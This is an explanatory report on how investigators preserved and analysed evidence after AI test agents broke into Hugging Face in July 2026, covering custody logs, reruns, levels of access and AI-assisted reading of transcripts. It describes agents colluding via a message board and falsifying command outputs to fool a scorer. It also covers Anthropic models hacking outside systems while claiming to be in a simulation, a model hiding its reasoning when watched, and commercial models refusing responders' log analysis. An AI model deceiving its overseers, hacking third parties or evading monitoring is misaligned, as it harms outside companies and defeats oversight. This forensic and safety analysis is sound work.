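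hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the logging software includes each entry's hash in the next entry, altering or removing an old entry changes every later hash. If the software also sends its latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, an intruder who takes over the server can rewrite at most the past hour unnoticed. The intruder can still add false entries from then on.

A hash of the weights, taken at the right time, can identify exactly which model a company has kept. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Because encrypting a file changes its hash, OpenAI would need a hash from before the move and a custody record of each change since to prove later that the stored model is the one that attacked Hugging Face.

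For each copy, the custody log should list who made it, when, from which machine and with what tool, its hash, and everyone who has handled it. Companies still improvise custody records when evidence passes between them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little work on custody across organisations and no standard way for a developer to hand evidence to outsiders.

The log should also note how far off each machine's clock was. Hugging Face's recovered actions begin at 02:28 UTC on July 9, but OpenAI says agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30. The companies may be counting different things, since Hugging Face's total includes test submissions as well as commands, or one of the clocks may have been wrong. Recording each machine's clock error would help investigators tell which explanation is right.

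### Why running the model again is a poor substitute

If a long transcript is missing, giving the model the same task again is unlikely to reproduce it. A language model calculates probabilities for each next piece of text, and the software usually picks at random according to them. Suppose a run contains 1,000 choices and each has a 99.9% chance of coming out the same way again. The chance that the whole run repeats is about 37%. With 10,000 choices it falls to about one in 22,000, and many of the July transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

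A developer can record the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random picks, to help reproduce a run. But small differences in how chips group and round their calculations can still change a choice. An exact rerun would also need the same messages to arrive at the same moments, because each agent in July was reacting to messages from hundreds of others.

The model may also have changed. A provider can update a model, or route requests to a different version, without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves transcripts and the version labels the firm was given, then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the version it tests may not be the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable,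 dated record that ties each piece of behaviour to the exact model version, settings, retrieval store and serving software behind it. They write that the EU's AI Act moves towards such a record but does not define one.

Reruns are better for measuring how often a model does something, as in the experiments on Kimi, but rare behaviour takes many runs to detect. Anthropic found a rate of about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that had fixed nothing would still have about a 96% chance of seeing no problem in 1,000 reruns. It would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

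### A worked example: the first 72 hours

No standard yet sets a timetable for preserving evidence when two companies are involved. This example applies the order of volatility to a simple case in which a developer is testing its own agent, the agent breaks into a hosting company, and the hosting company can identify the developer from a network address. The timetable starts when the hosting company's alarm goes off.

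| Hours | Harmed company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Cuts affected machines off the network, pauses them and saves their memory. Stops automatic log deletion. Revokes credentials it knows are stolen and keeps a record of them. Opens a custody log. | Does not know yet |
| 1–4 | Sends the developer a preservation notice. Asks suppliers to copy any machine the agent used. Copies disks, server logs and files the agent left behind. | Stops deletion for every run in the time window. Pauses matching runs and saves their context windows and memory. |
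| 4–24 | Hashes its copies. Takes snapshots of databases and access settings. Sends the developer file names and event times. | Copies serving logs, transcripts and any shared service the agents could write to. Records model versions, settings and random seeds. Hashes the copies and the weights. |
| 24–48 | Exchanges lists of hashes with the developer and compares clocks. Looks for gaps in the combined timeline. | Does the same, and searches for related runs outside the original time window |
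| 48–72 | Saves staff messages, tickets and shift notes. Checks that its copies open. Only then rebuilds the paused machines. | Saves training data, reward records, change history and staff records. Checks that its copies open. |

Stopping the harm and saving the evidence are most likely to conflict in the first hour. Disconnecting a machine from the network does both, because the intruder loses access while the machine's memory stays intact. Revoking a credential destroys no evidence if the company keeps a record of the old one. Hugging Face could still recognise the two credentials it had replaced, which linked its investigation to OpenAI's.

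To compare clocks, the companies pick events that both of them recorded, such as ten file uploads. If the uploads consistently appear 135 seconds later in the hosting company's logs than in the developer's, one of the clocks is probably wrong by about that much. The companies note the difference in the custody log and leave the original times unchanged.

In the real case, the two columns were about a week apart. That delay didn't harm the weights, which would have survived for months, but everything in the top rows of the order of volatility had to be preserved much sooner.

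### Keeping logs that users want deleted

Transcripts can contain people's private conversations, and a court in New York has already had to decide which ones a company must keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without proper compensation. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

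OpenAI called the order an overreach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, but its challenges failed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered chats that people had deleted for other reasons.

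On October 9, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the order by agreement, releasing OpenAI from keeping newly deleted chats from September 26 onwards. OpenAI still had to keep the older data, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI (2025) said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data, from April to September, and that it would not hand the data to the newspaper or the court at that point.

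The order covered both ChatGPT conversations and content from the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Customers' agents often run through the API, so a similar order after an AI incident could preserve the relevant transcripts, along with a vast number of irrelevant ones. An incident investigation can usually request much less. The July inquiry needed transcripts of OpenAI's own tests over a few days, but no ChatGPT users' conversations. When a customer's agent causes the harm, a hold on that customer's account for the relevant dates would preserve the evidence without affecting anyone else's chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* also suggests that there is room for proportionate arrangements that respect privacy.

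The geographical exception would be awkward to copy, because an investigation on the same terms could lose the transcripts of any agent whose operator was in Europe. Restricted access is worth copying, for security as well as privacy. HiddenLayer found a database credential among the files the agents had left in public, and it would keep working until someone replaced it. Investigators have to keep such files intact, so the owner should replace the credentials first and the custodian should limit who can open the copies.

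If a deployer's agreement stops the developer from storing transcripts, a hold on the developer's records will not preserve them. The preservation notice has to reach the deployer before the deployer's logs expire.

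## What access to logs, weights and staff do investigators need?

Preserving evidence helps only if investigators can access it. METR's questions about scope, character and root cause come from *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework it published on July 28, 2026. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR wants developers to log misbehaviour routinely and to have outside researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst cases. The Decoder lists the access those researchers would need. Wijk and colleagues, who started work at OpenAI the day after the framework was published, had some of that access.

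| METR's question | Access that would help answer it | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards? | Complete transcripts or test environments, and interviews with staff | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop, and did they deceive or collude? | Complete transcripts | Transcripts with chains of thought, and the message board |
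| Would the agents have gone further in other circumstances? | The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Which training reinforced the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of training data, and retraining with some data removed | Nothing |
| Would the planned fix deal with the cause? | Training records, and the ability to run the model with the fix | Nothing |

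The last three questions were outside the scope that OpenAI had agreed with the investigators.

Investigators would search the training data by giving a language model a written description of the behaviour and having it flag matching examples. The results would show how often the behaviour came up in training. METR also suggests a stronger test called ablation, which means retraining the model under investigation without part of the data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

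Investigators also need to search the company's systems themselves. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI, but they couldn't search its systems directly. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then substantially revised their report.

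A developer can accidentally overlook incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the six runs found in its first review. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed, which led it to a seventh run and a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

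Staff can explain things that the logs leave out. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, which might explain why they so readily took orders from the message board. But the nine people they interviewed were researchers studying the incident. Investigators would probably have to talk to the people who ran the systems to learn why on-call staff let the tests continue on June 27, or what stopped so many agents at once on July 12. Staff must also be free to answer. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, permits its employees to share confidential information.

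### What each level of access can support

Dehghantanha and Homayoun set out what investigators can do at each level of access, and how far their conclusions can go.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Weights and training records, plus logs | Logs, instructions, tool calls and retrieved documents | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Methods | Trace behaviour to training examples, compare weights with a known good version, inspect internal calculations | Match logs against each other, replay inputs through the parts within reach | Probe the model from outside, or build a substitute that imitates it |
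| Conclusion | A detailed causal account that others can reproduce | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction | A pattern of harmful behaviour, with low confidence about the cause |

In the example of the financial firm whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product, the firm has licensed the assistant from a developer and connected it to a tool for making transactions. The assistant later makes an unauthorised transaction as well. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular use), corrupted a document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool.

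The firm, as the deployer, has grey-box access. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and its logs show that the checks on transactions ran as configured, so it has medium confidence in its account. The developer has white-box access and traces with high confidence the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The regulator has only black-box access. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic by testing a substitute model, but it can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its input, so its confidence is low.

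The example and its confidence ratings are invented, and the ratings describe how sure each party can be of its own finding. The regulator has no reason to share the developer's high confidence unless it can check the work, particularly since a finding of poisoned data would help a developer that wants to blame a saboteur. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that white-box methods give indications, not automatic proof. In large models, the results are often approximate and hard for others to repeat.

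In practice, an investigator's access may not match any one column. In July, Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' chains of thought, which goes well beyond black-box access. But they couldn't query the main model at all, which black-box access to a working model would have allowed.

Researchers have debated how much access an AI audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that query access carries fewer risks than stronger access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The July investigators had too little access to the main model by either standard.

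### Testing an explanation by changing one thing

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for working out why a model took an action. Investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations and identify what each one predicts. They then return the model to a point just before the action, change one thing and let it continue. They repeat this many times because the model's choices are partly random. If the model takes the action less often, the thing they changed probably mattered.

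Investigators need at least a saved transcript and a snapshot of the agent's files. If the agent used live websites, investigators may not be able to get the sites' original responses again, but they can have another language model simulate them.

Anthropic used this method on its own incidents. In one, it told Claude Mythos 5 that a security test had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took this at face value and described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment.

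If the model was simply mistaken about whether the internet was real, stronger evidence should have made it stop. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, after editing the preceding output to look more real, for example by adding certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only telling it outright that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless and concedes that it should not have based such strong claims only on Claude's stated beliefs.

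The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero, so clearer limits would probably have prevented that attack. Clearer limits might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which stopped in 90% of reruns when it had just read a reminder of the task's limits, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

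Reruns can also show that a reassuring event was luck. A third model, an internal research prototype, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

Wijk and colleagues had only transcripts of OpenAI's main model, and Anthropic at first drew the wrong conclusion from the same kind of evidence. The messages and tool calls strongly support their account of what the agents did. Their explanation of why the agents did it relies more on what the agents wrote about themselves, and the investigators could not test it on the main model.

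Anthropic acknowledges that its reruns are imperfect too. An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it, and simulated websites don't behave exactly like real ones. The reruns are also simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is correct.

### How many reruns are enough?

Repeating a whole task from the beginning is an expensive way to see a rare behaviour again. The estimate of about 70,000 reruns starts from Anthropic's first count, which gives a rate of p = 6/141,006. If every rerun has the same chance p of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is:

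1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, investigators need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 70,400

Each of Anthropic's incident runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At that length, 70,400 reruns would take at least 700,000 hours in total, although many could run at once.

The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent and the conditions are equal, and Anthropic's six runs fit neither assumption well. They involved three models and three scenarios, and in four of them the model attacked the same company. Rerunning only the scenario with the confusing company name might reproduce the behaviour quickly. If it occurs in one run in ten, 29 reruns would give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test with no route to the internet might never produce another such break-in, however many times it is run.

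The rate also depends on which runs investigators count. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but those transcripts include training runs and tests unrelated to security. Six events is also a small sample. Even if the runs had been independent, the number of reruns needed could be anywhere from about 32,000 to 192,000, based on a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate.

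A developer's report of thousands of clean reruns after a fix shows little unless the reruns recreated the conditions that led to the act. Investigators need far fewer reruns if they start each one just before the act. If the model goes ahead 45% of the time from that point, a few dozen reruns are enough to show a drop to nearly zero.

### Tracing the behaviour back to training

Anthropic also tried to find the source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. It had a language model flag training episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule. The share of flagged episodes fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this behavior, the share should have risen.

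Anthropic then took a version of the model saved midway through training and trained it on more exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these exercises rewarded the model for accepting failure at impossible tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. This experiment is close to the ablation that METR proposes, except that Anthropic added training material and METR would remove it. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake.

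It found no single root cause, even with its own staff and training records. METR asks for the right evidence in its framework, but an outside team could get all of it and still not reach a definite answer.

### Running a model without holding its weights

Investigators can run a model without having a copy of it. Customers of commercial models do this by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. A developer can give investigators the same kind of access or one of several stronger forms.

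| Form of access | What investigators can do | What they have to trust | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled queries | Rerun and edit transcripts on the developer's servers | That the developer is running the right model | Misuse of a model whose safety filters are off |
| Work on the developer's premises | Also read confidential records and question staff | That the records they see are complete | Exposure of trade secrets |
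| Secure enclave | Run agreed tests on weights that they cannot copy | The chip maker and whoever guards the hardware | Tampering with the hardware |
| Transfer of weights | Run any test, including inspecting and altering the model | That the weights are the right ones | Theft of the model |

To run useful controlled queries, investigators need more access than a customer normally gets. They need the exact model version involved and the ability to edit its earlier reasoning and the results of its tool calls. They may also need the safety filters turned off. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July evidence, its cybersecurity filters interfered with the work until OpenAI disabled them. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. However, the developer can see every query, and so can tell which explanations the investigators are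 pursuing.

Investigators who work on the developer's premises can see sensitive records without taking copies away. They can also more easily ask staff what a file means or request another one, but the developer still decides what they can open.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer chip that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what an enclave is running. The chip hashes the code and settings loaded into the enclave, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed report includes a random value chosen by the outsider, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the hash also covers the weights, investigators can compare it with one taken at the time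 of the incident to confirm that they are testing the same model.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that confidential testing of this kind protects the developer's commercial secrets and makes it harder for the developer to game the test. But the largest models run on many chips at once, and a trusted result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that enclaves generally cannot make internet requests. Investigators who want to replay an agent's run would therefore have to supply recorded or simulated websites. The lack of internet access is also a useful safeguard if the model has broken into other companies before.

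Enclaves are not built to resist physical tampering, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of the temptation to rely on them more than is justified. Whoever houses the machines has to protect them from physical attack. If that is the developer under investigation, investigators still have to trust it, so a third party would be a better host.

Transferring the weights gives investigators the most freedom, but a thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely. Attackers target even careful investigators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a store of unreleased models would attract more determined ones.

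The investigators would not need their own copy of the model to answer most of METR's questions. Anthropic's most informative results came from editing transcripts and rerunning them. An outsider could do this with controlled queries, combined with on-site access to training records. An enclave would be most useful when the investigators doubt that the developer is running the right model.

### The model nobody could query

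None of these arrangements was available for the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues only that it had done this following the incident. The obvious explanation is containment. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's network on July 19, and on July 29, the day OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms, OpenAI staff were shutting down one last version from the model's family. Starting new copies for the investigators that week would have been hard to justify.

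The case for keeping the model encrypted was weaker by the investigators' last visit, in mid-August. Anyone with the key can decrypt the model, and OpenAI could have allowed a supervised test while keeping the model closed to ordinary research. Investigators could have given it an edited transcript and read what it wrote next, without connecting any live tools to carry out its commands. Anthropic tested its own research prototype this way after the prototype had broken into an outside company's system. Decrypting OpenAI's model would still have created another copy to protect, and that copy would have been more dangerous than Anthropic's prototype, which had acted alone.

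The investigators had no access to the model, so they couldn't test rival explanations for why agents obeyed orders posted on the message board. The agents might have obeyed because of their training in teamwork, because they mistook the messages for legitimate instructions, or because they expected help with their own tasks. With access, an investigator could have returned an agent to the moment it found the board and changed one thing, such as labelling the messages as coming from an outsider or making them useless for the agent's task.

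Testing other models can partly substitute for access to the model that caused the harm. Anthropic ran nine models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The only one that attacked was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating, and it did so in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded its model for cheating. But Anthropic tested a different company's models in a deliberately easy simulation, so the result can't show what caused the July attack.

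Anthropic said in July that METR's review of Anthropic's own incidents would include sampling access, the ability to query the models involved. When it later described the signed agreement, Anthropic mentioned access to transcripts and staff but not sampling, though it didn't say the list was complete.

### When the reasoning is harder to read

The July investigators could at least read what the locked model had written while it worked, but newer models may leave less to read. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the company had described its new GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" and had seen signs that the model concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. He added that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on in the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make similar investigations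 harder.

Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had assessed two of these changes, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". Recurrent depth generally means that a model passes its intermediate calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its work can happen without appearing as text.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators need to read a model's chain of thought because that is how they get ideas about what to ask. Some researchers think it is enough if a monitor can still predict from the written reasoning whether a model is misbehaving, but even a perfect monitor that answered any yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour would not tell investigators which questions to ask. In July, for example, the agents' own writing revealed their mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts, which nobody would have thought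 to test for from the server logs alone.

If the text becomes less informative, investigators will depend more on white-box access to a model's internal calculations, but the tools for interpreting those calculations are still unreliable. Anthropic used one to examine 234 actions during which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of them, the tool detected a sign that the model was representing its surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

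## Can the findings be trusted if logs were altered and AI did the reading?

The agents falsified some entries in the July transcripts. Intruders in ordinary break-ins also falsify logs, but investigators can usually read the suspicious ones themselves. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face.

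### The falsified entries

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These transcripts show a command with a result it did not produce. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the output of a command that should have printed "REAL".

The agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering what it would see. In the cases the researchers saw, agents who explained this interest always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not alter their chains of thought, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read them. This helped the investigators, because the agents wrote openly there about whether a fake had worked.

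Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed large-scale falsification. An agent had to prepare its fakes with actions that appear in the transcript. Hiding those actions too would have taken far more skill than any fake the researchers found, and they would expect to have also seen some attempts of middling quality, but they saw none. Agents also tried to rewrite their history by editing log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system recorded separately.

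The researchers could not rule out undetected fakes, because a perfect fake would leave nothing to find, and their search also missed imperfect ones. The scan that counted 96 transcripts missed several cases they knew about from elsewhere, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is best read as a minimum. An earlier scan for deception had not picked up the falsified results, which the researchers discovered only on their third visit, in mid-August. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's systems between July 13 and 19, which might have given them new ways to alter old records.

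A few undetected fakes would do little to change the main account of the attack, because hundreds of agents described it in their messages and reasoning. They would matter more for a claim about one agent, such as that it never opened a particular file.

Names on the message board were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but fewer than 1% of the messages the researchers studied are signed. Wijk and colleagues instead attributed messages by finding the transcript of the agent that wrote them. Earlier, when they had a smaller set of transcripts, they were not sure that a name always belonged to the same agent.

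The agents also put false descriptions into Hugging Face's records. One agent opened a malicious request to change code in a private repository and labelled it "temporary diagnostics". The system correctly recorded that someone had opened the request, but the agent had written the explanation attached to it.

### Why people could not read it all

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, reading them all would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

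The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol scan the full collection twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model explained each passage it flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Further copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, then wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked passages by hand where they could, but they had to trust much of the analysis without checking it, and for some scans they did not have time to read much of it.

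Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One copy of the model left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the malicious request to Hugging Face did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the researchers asked another copy of the model to review the case, the bias got worse. The second copy replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from the message board. The board consisted of other agents involved in the same hacking, so its approval did not make the request legitimate.

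Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them. Copies of it had knowingly worked with other agents on forbidden activity in July, and reading about this might have encouraged more collusion. The researchers noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

The investigators nevertheless judged that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. They also believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, so they are less sure of their account than they would be for an incident small enough for people to read the logs themselves.

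The finding about why the agents attacked Hugging Face depends heavily on this AI reading. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of earlier runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the first for about 60% and the second for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's original theory, that the intruder wanted to steal solutions, may therefore be less wrong than the headline finding suggests.

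People can more easily correct what a model flags than what it skips. One scan for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits. The researchers reviewed all ten and concluded that between three and six were real. They had no comparable way to count the cases the scan missed.

### When a model refuses to read the evidence

Hugging Face did not at first name the commercial models that had refused to analyse its logs. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face later said the models "refused a large part of that work."

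Hugging Face complained that the safety filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." A filter cannot rely on a user's claim to be a responder, because an attacker could make the same claim. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters, but the developer had invited them in and could switch the filters off. A company under attack has no time to negotiate this. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test, before they need it, a capable model that they can run on their own machines. Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, gives boards much the same advice and compares such a model to backups and forensic tools. A small company may not be able to afford the hardware, so it would need a specialist firm or a provider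 that had agreed in advance to relax its filters.

By switching to GLM-5.2, Hugging Face also avoided a conflict of interest that it did not yet know about. The model's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, had no part in the attack. If Hugging Face had found an OpenAI model that would do the work, it would have relied on the suspect's own product to read the evidence.

Hugging Face's analysis was easier for people to check because it had much less text. The company sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups, according to its summary on Schneier on Security. At ten seconds an action, one person could look through the whole list in about 49 hours, which would be enough to catch an invented event but not to understand every command. Hugging Face's first disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2.

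### Estimating how much is missing

Even a careful reader can analyse only the records investigators have. Wijk and colleagues looked for missing transcripts by tracing random messages from the board to their authors.

In August, this test exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. Of 100 messages in the sample, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers could trace only three of these to their authors in the 285 or so transcripts they had then. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the attack messages, the chance of tracing six or fewer of the 15 would have been about three in a million. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them.

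The researchers took a new sample of 100 messages to test the fuller set that OpenAI then provided. Suppose they had found the author of every one. Some authors could still be missing from the collection, because a random sample can happen to avoid them. If a share p of all messages has no author in the collection, the chance that 100 random messages include none of these is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

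p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A perfect result would therefore have allowed the researchers to say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3% of the messages lacked an author. The actual result was slightly worse, because they could not attribute one of the messages to any agent. With one miss in 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%. Larger samples give tighter limits:

| Messages sampled | Most that could lack an author, if the search finds them all | The same, if the search misses one |
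|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, which is reasonable, since their best guess from the sample would be 99%. But the board held about 63,000 messages apart from shared files, and 4.7% of those is nearly 3,000. Any one of those could matter as much as the post that shared the Hugging Face credentials. A sample of 100 can show that the researchers have most of the activity, but not that they have every important message.

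An agent's transcript can also be incomplete. The researchers could not find the exact action behind seven of the 100 messages. By the same method, up to about 13% of such actions could be missing. The researchers estimate that they have a little over 90% of the activity, which is within that limit.

The sample also came only from the main message board, so it missed any agent that used only the outside storage account or the smaller boards elsewhere in Artifactory, or that read the main board without posting. The researchers' scans suggest that these other channels carried a small minority of the communication, but that estimate also depends on the AI reader.

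GPT-5.6 Sol also did the tracing. OpenAI's more thorough search in August found twice as many authors, so the model had missed some earlier. Missed authors make a collection look less complete than it is, while any messages matched to the wrong agent would make it look more complete. People should therefore check a sample of the matches as well as the misses.

### Ways to check the findings

The harmed company's logs are the best check on a falsified transcript, because the agent would also have to falsify records on a second set of machines. The transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on July 13, since they show agents finding that their stolen credentials no longer worked. Investigators could check individual actions the same way by picking, say, 100 commands from Hugging Face's server logs and looking for each in OpenAI's transcripts. This would also measure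 how complete the transcripts are without relying on the message board.

The companies could compare their lists of stolen material too. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the security tests. OpenAI describes several private files the agents took, including one of 731 megabytes from a user's account. If either company listed an item that the other could not find, investigators would know what to examine next.

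Investigators can't use Hugging Face's logs to confirm events that didn't involve its servers, such as the agents' tests of their fakes inside OpenAI's environment. The agents also gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's machines, so investigators should prefer logs from machines the agents did not control. Wijk and colleagues got both of their main sources from OpenAI and relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

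A developer can also keep its logs where an agent has no permission to write. In July, this protected the transcripts from agents who tried to edit them afterwards, but it did not stop agents from falsifying results before the system recorded them. Neither write protection nor a hash can detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. To catch one, the developer needs a second record from another point in the system, such as network traffic or the machine that received the command. Agents that gain administrator access may be able to reach that record too, unless it is stored on a separate system.

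Another developer's model could also read the logs. It would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies, and it would have no involvement in the incident that could bias its reading. Two models can still make the same mistake, and an agent's persuasive account of its own actions may sway both. A second reading could also be expensive, since Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of credits on their analysis. Developers may also object to sending confidential transcripts to a rival. OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would keep the transcripts there, but that model might analyze them less well.

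People can measure how much the AI readers miss by reading a random sample of the material that the models marked as clean. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,200 unflagged transcripts contain a falsified entry, they would have to read about 260 in full and find no falsified entries. At 50 hours each, this would take one person more than six years. Short extracts are quicker to read, but Wijk and colleagues found them hard to understand without the surrounding text.

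An easier test is to plant known fakes in copies of some transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds. If it finds 80 of 100, it probably misses about a fifth of fakes like those. Investigators still won't know how many it misses of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

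## How are cyberattacks across companies investigated, and what carries over?

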